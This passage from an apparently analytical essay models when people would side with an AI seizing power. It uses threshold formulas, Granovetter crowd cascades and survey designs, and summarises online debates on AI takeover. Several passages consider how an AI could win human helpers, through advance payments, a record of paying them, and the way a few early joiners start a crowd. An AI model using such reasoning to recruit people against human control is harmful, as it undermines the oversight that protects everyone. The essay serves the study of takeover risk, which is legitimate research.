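| High identity cost, full trust (K = 6, q = 1) | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Low identity cost, half trust (K = 2, q = 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

As the prize grows, identity cost becomes almost irrelevant. But when B and C are equal, someone who sees a 50% chance of being paid will need at least a two-thirds chance of victory, however large the prize. When lives are at stake, doubt about the promise could therefore matter more than identity cost.

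The formula assumes that an unrewarded helper would be no worse off than people who stayed out. But a new ruler might have reasons to get rid of his helpers, for instance because they know how he won. If the person in the example expected to lose another 4 units whenever the winner didn't reward him, his threshold would be 0.92 instead of 0.8.

Human factions break promises too, so q is below 1 for them as well. If K is 2 for both sides, and q is 0.8 for the human faction and 0.5 for the AI, the thresholds would be 0.67 and 0.80, and the 13-percentage-point gap would come entirely from greater distrust of the AI.

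Existing experiments rarely separate reluctance from distrust. Jiang's selectors avoided bots at first even though they expected slightly more money back from them, which looks like reluctance without distrust. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans, and also said they cared less about equality when it was deciding. They trusted it less when they moved first mainly because of the lower ratings, and repaid it less because they cared less about equality. It is also hard to tell whether reluctance or distrust explains why the Tajiks would not inform through a Pashtun official.

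### Whether an AI would have a reason to pay

A human who wins power usually needs people to keep it. As Davidson and colleagues point out, even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. This gives a new ruler a reason to reward his helpers, as the Spaniards had some reason to reward the Tlaxcalans. He will need them again, and others he needs will notice how he treats them.

An AI that could do all this work itself would have no such reason, but neither would a human ruler whose AI systems could replace his people. Davidson and colleagues warn that such a ruler could discard even his closest allies. If an advanced AI were competing for power with a human faction that also had advanced AI, a recruit might have to doubt both sides' promises about equally, so distrust would add little to the gap between his thresholds. The gap would be widest when the human rival still depended on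 people.

People who debate AI takeover online disagree about whether an AI's helpers could expect a reward. One person imagined a cruel alien species that rules over humans and is building AI, and said he would probably side with the AI, expecting a decent chance of some reward. He reasoned that AI systems could coordinate well and shape their successors deliberately, so a later system might reward people who had helped an earlier one. The aliens, he thought, would probably fail to keep their promises, as human societies do, even if the individuals who made them meant well.

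An opponent replied that if an AI could make promises people had good reason to believe, it could get much of what it wanted by working, trading and persuading, and would have less need to take over by force. People could be paid well while their influence slowly declined. Someone who expects a violent takeover should therefore explain why the AI can make a believable promise to its helpers but not to everyone else.

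Others answered that, early on, an AI that wants total power would look much like one content to live beside people, so a good early record would be weak evidence of what an AI would do after winning.

The most serious objection is that the AI might not keep its promises. Helpers would get their reward only after it had won, when it might no longer need them. Human usurpers raise the same problem, but they can't stop needing other people as completely as an AI could. Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated readily with AI agents that sometimes broke their word, but those participants played several rounds and risked little in each. A helper who went unrewarded after a takeover would have no later round in which to stop cooperating.

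The debaters also disagree about how long an AI would need people after winning. One thought it would need at least thousands of humanlike robots to run power stations, drive lorries and build more robots. Another thought it could manage with existing chips and salvaged machinery for years. If it did need human workers for a while, it would have a reason to pay them during that time, and a person who mainly wanted to survive the next few years might find this enough reason to side with it.

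A person's willingness to help an AI also depends on what he expects to happen to everyone else. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Someone who took this to include himself would see no reward in joining. If he thought the AI would spare its helpers, B would be enormous, but he would have to believe that it would make an exception for him after harming everyone else. Some people might believe this because they expect a more intelligent agent to be more moral.

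An AI could avoid some of this doubt by paying in advance. A helper keeps the advance whoever wins, so it has the same effect in the rule as a lower K. In the example with q at 0.5 and K at 2, an advance worth 4 units would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.53. The helper might still lose the money if the other side won and confiscated it. Money is easy to pay early, but nobody can provide protection from a future ruler in advance. Doubt would therefore matter most to people who joined because they feared what the AI would do to those who stayed out.

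## Turn the evidence into thresholds and design a direct test

The threshold rule describes one person deciding alone. In a real struggle for power, each person who joined a side would make its victory more likely, giving others a reason to join. A small extra reluctance to side with an AI could therefore have a very large effect, or almost none, on how many people did so.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people think an AI with no human helpers has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and that each of a hundred potential helpers would add half a percentage point by joining. Someone who requires a 60 per cent chance will wait until 40 others have joined, and someone who requires 80 per cent will wait for 80. In crowd models, a person's "threshold" is the number of others who must join first.

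### How a crowd starts or stops

Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 joins without anyone else. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have joined.

If everyone became slightly more reluctant, so that each threshold rose by one, nobody would join, because nobody would be willing to go first. With the invented odds above, half a percentage point of extra reluctance per person would be enough. If the most reluctant person, whose threshold is now 100, then became so attached to the AI that he would join alone, the thresholds would run from 0 to 99 again and all hundred people would join.

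Real thresholds would probably cluster around an average, so Granovetter also worked out what happens when they follow a bell curve. At each step, everyone whose threshold is no higher than the previous total joins, and the process ends when the total stops growing. He found that with an average threshold of 25, turnout stays at about six or below until the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100. The table applies his method to two averages.

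| Average threshold | Standard deviation | People who join, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | about 4 |
| 25 | 14 | nearly all |
| 30 | 14 | about 2 |
| 30 | 17 | nearly all |

At a standard deviation of 14, raising the average threshold by five people cuts turnout from almost everybody to two people. But the more reluctant crowd still joins in full if its members' thresholds vary more, because a wider spread puts more people at the low end, where a crowd starts. People who refuse to side with an AI on principle also widen the spread but cannot start a crowd, though the small minorities attached to particular models might.

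Chance also affects whether a crowd contains such people. If a hundred people come at random from a population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody will go first and a 14 per cent chance that one person will go first and nobody will follow. An AI could therefore find many helpers in one city and none in another where people felt the same about it, so neither result would be good evidence of how loyal people were to humanity.

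Real crowds may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small gaps between thresholds. Friendships can either encourage people to join or keep a crowd from growing. Granovetter describes a man with a threshold of 50 per cent who sees 48 people in a hundred join. If he gives his friends double weight, and 15 of his 20 friends have joined, the share will seem to him to be 52.5 per cent, and he will join too. But when a colleague of Granovetter's simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was that only one person joined. An AI's helpers would also have reason to keep quiet, so people who would otherwise follow them might not know about them.

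### What people say they would do

Asking people about their thresholds may give misleading answers, because people can be very bad at predicting conduct under pressure. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) gave 14 Yale psychology students a detailed description of his experiment and asked how many of 100 Americans would go on to the strongest shock. Their guesses ranged from none to three, with an average of 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 participants (65 per cent) did. Psychiatrists predicted no better, expecting about one person in a thousand to go that far, according to Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*.

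These were guesses about strangers, and people might predict their own behavior better. But someone reading about the experiment doesn't face a stern man in a grey coat telling him he has no choice. People who answer a survey about joining an AI also answer without the fear and pressure from others that they would feel in the real situation.

Two later studies compared survey answers with real decisions. Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens, based on a leaflet listing facts such as the applicant's age, education and country of origin. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked a sample of 1,979 citizens of these places to judge invented applicants described by the same kinds of facts. In the real votes, the rejection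 rate for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for similar Dutch applicants.

The survey's accuracy depended heavily on its format. When respondents compared two applicants in a table, the survey reproduced the effect of each fact to within 2 percentage points on average. When they read a paragraph about a single applicant, they showed no clear bias by origin, although the real leaflets had used much the same format. The researchers think that comparing two applicants kept people's attention. A separate sample of university students and staff gave misleading results even with a paired table. Even the best version underestimated rejections overall, predicting that voters would reject 21 per cent of applicants when they had rejected 37 per cent.

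Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, had less success. They sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships, and the employers invited applicants with Turkish names 7 percentage points less often than those with German names. Eight weeks later, 480 of the same employers judged nearly identical applicants in a survey and showed no such gap, even among those who took the most time and those least inclined to give socially acceptable answers. The survey also failed on a less sensitive subject, as employers marked down applicants who had dropped out of university, which they had not done when responding to the applications.

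In both countries, the respectable answer was to treat outsiders fairly. When an AI is seizing power, the respectable answer is probably to refuse to support it, so a survey seems more likely to overstate people's reluctance than to understate it. The error could be large because, as *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* explains, the theory of planned behaviour implies that intentions predict behaviour less well when the personal risk is high.

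### The missing experiment

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) may be the published study that comes closest to asking people to choose between an AI and a human contender. Its first experiment varied whether an imaginary AI assistant was autonomous, and measured how much of a mind people saw in it, how threatened they felt and whether they favoured banning advanced AI, but it didn't require them to take a side.

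A direct test could begin with a short story, or vignette, in which the respondent works at a power station in a country whose government is losing control. A contender for power asks for help, and the respondent can give it or stay out. If the contender loses, its helpers go to prison for five years. That penalty is the same in every version, and a computer picks the other facts at random.

| Fact | Versions |
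|---|---|
| Contender | a rival party at home; a foreign power; an AI acting on its own; a human leader backed by an AI |
| Chance of victory | 20, 40, 60, 80 or 95 per cent |
| Reward for helpers | a month's pay; a well-paid post; protection for the helper's family |
| Record as a payer | has rewarded five in ten, or nine in ten, of its earlier helpers |
| Colleagues who have joined | 1, 10 or 50 per cent |

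Based on the Swiss result, the test would show respondents two offers side by side in a table. They would accept or reject each one separately, because a forced choice would hide people who wanted neither.

The main result is the extra chance of victory people demand of the AI. Suppose that raising a side's chance of victory by 10 percentage points leads another 4 per cent of respondents to join it, and that replacing the rival party with an AI, with everything else equal, deters 6 per cent. The AI's chance of victory would then have to be 15 points higher than the party's (6 divided by 0.4) for people to join it as often.

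That figure is an average, but whether a crowd forms depends on its first joiners. In a second part, respondents would consider a single contender at steadily rising odds and mark the point at which they would join, or answer "never". The researchers could then apply Granovetter's calculation to these thresholds. They would also need to look for unusual people deliberately. If one person in a thousand would join an AI at very low odds, a random sample of 2,000 has about a one in seven chance of including no such person. Recruiting extra respondents among heavy users of AI companions would help, provided the researchers analysed them separately.

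Respondents to the vignettes might assume that a company secretly controls the AI, or not believe that the AI has paid nine out of ten helpers. The survey should therefore ask afterwards who they thought was in charge and whether they expected to be paid. Seeing an AI next to a human might also exaggerate the difference between them, as may have happened when Dvorak's participants answered for a person and ChatGPT together. The survey could check this by showing half of the respondents only one kind of contender.

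The largest problem is that the prison and the reward are imaginary. A game with real money could serve as a partial check, as the Swiss ballots did. Players would start on a human team and could desert, at their teammates' expense, to an AI or to a rival human team with known odds of winning. If the AI's disadvantage differed greatly between the game and the vignettes, the vignettes would deserve little trust. Agreement would support them only modestly, since nobody can run the game at the stakes of a war.

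### Hidden answers and guesses about other people

Some respondents might be ashamed to say that they would help an AI. A list experiment hides each person's answer. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I would move abroad for work", and reports only how many are true. A second group reads the same four and a fifth, "I would help an AI take power if it seemed likely to win". If the second group's average is 0.12 higher, about 12 per cent of its members must have counted the fifth statement. A third group would read the same four and a version of the fifth about a human rival.

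Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that direct answers are usually wrong by less than 10 percentage points. One exception is support for authoritarian regimes, which people overstate. They argue that people distort an answer only if they care how someone will react, think that person could find out what they said, believe that person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. Someone filling in an anonymous survey today may not expect to suffer for their answer. But all four conditions could easily hold once an AI was close to winning, and people might then claim to support it when they didn't.

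Lists are also imprecise. If the number of statements that are true of a person typically varies by about one, an estimate from two groups of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If 10 per cent of people would help an AI, that share would be barely distinguishable from zero. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of just over 1 point. Lists also don't help when people don't know what they would do, and the German employers who seemed most candid were no better than the others at predicting their own decisions.

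Researchers could also ask how many people out of a hundred in the respondent's position would accept the offer, since people may attribute to others what they would not admit about themselves. But Milgram's students were also guessing about others, and their average was too low by a factor of more than 50. The answers would be more useful as a measure of how many others people expect to join, which affects whether they dare to join themselves. Researchers could pay for accurate guesses, as Wang and colleagues did in their Prisoner's Dilemma, but they could check them only against other respondents' answers, not against what people would really do.

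### Reading the results

If respondents demanded clearly better odds from the AI than from every human contender, including the foreign power, that would suggest people are more reluctant to side with a contender because it is nonhuman. If the AI needed better odds than the rival party but no better than the foreign power, people would simply be reluctant to help outsiders. The rewards and payment records would help explain any gap. A gap that shrank as the reward grew would suggest a fixed aversion based on identity, and one that remained only among people who doubted they would be paid would suggest distrust.

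Showing that people treat the AI and the human faction alike takes a large study. Suppose respondents accept about 30 per cent of offers, and odds affect them as in the earlier example. To measure the gap to within 5 points, researchers would need roughly 4,200 answers for each contender, and more if each person gave several. A small study could find no significant difference even if the gap were 15 points.

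People who hate or fear a particular human rival are the most likely to have a lower threshold for siding with the AI. The survey should therefore ask beforehand which party each respondent would least like to see in power, and use that party as the rival for some of them. The average threshold could also be higher for the AI even if more people had very low thresholds for it. The AI might then gather more helpers than the human rival despite being less popular, so the researchers should compare the lowest tenth of thresholds as well as the averages. If a human leader backed by an AI drew as much support as an ordinary rival, reluctance to join an AI openly would offer little protection against an AI that worked through people.

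Even with a reliable estimate of the gap, we would not know how many people would join. The Swiss survey measured the effect of an applicant's origin well but got the overall rejection rate wrong by 16 points, and an error of that size in the thresholds could change the prediction from nobody joining to everybody joining. Granovetter points out that thresholds also depend on the situation, and people may have different ones when they face a real contender. He describes a test by David Dozier, who used women's personal characteristics to predict when they would adopt family planning in Korean villages. Forecasts based on thresholds beat ordinary methods only when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in the thresholds.
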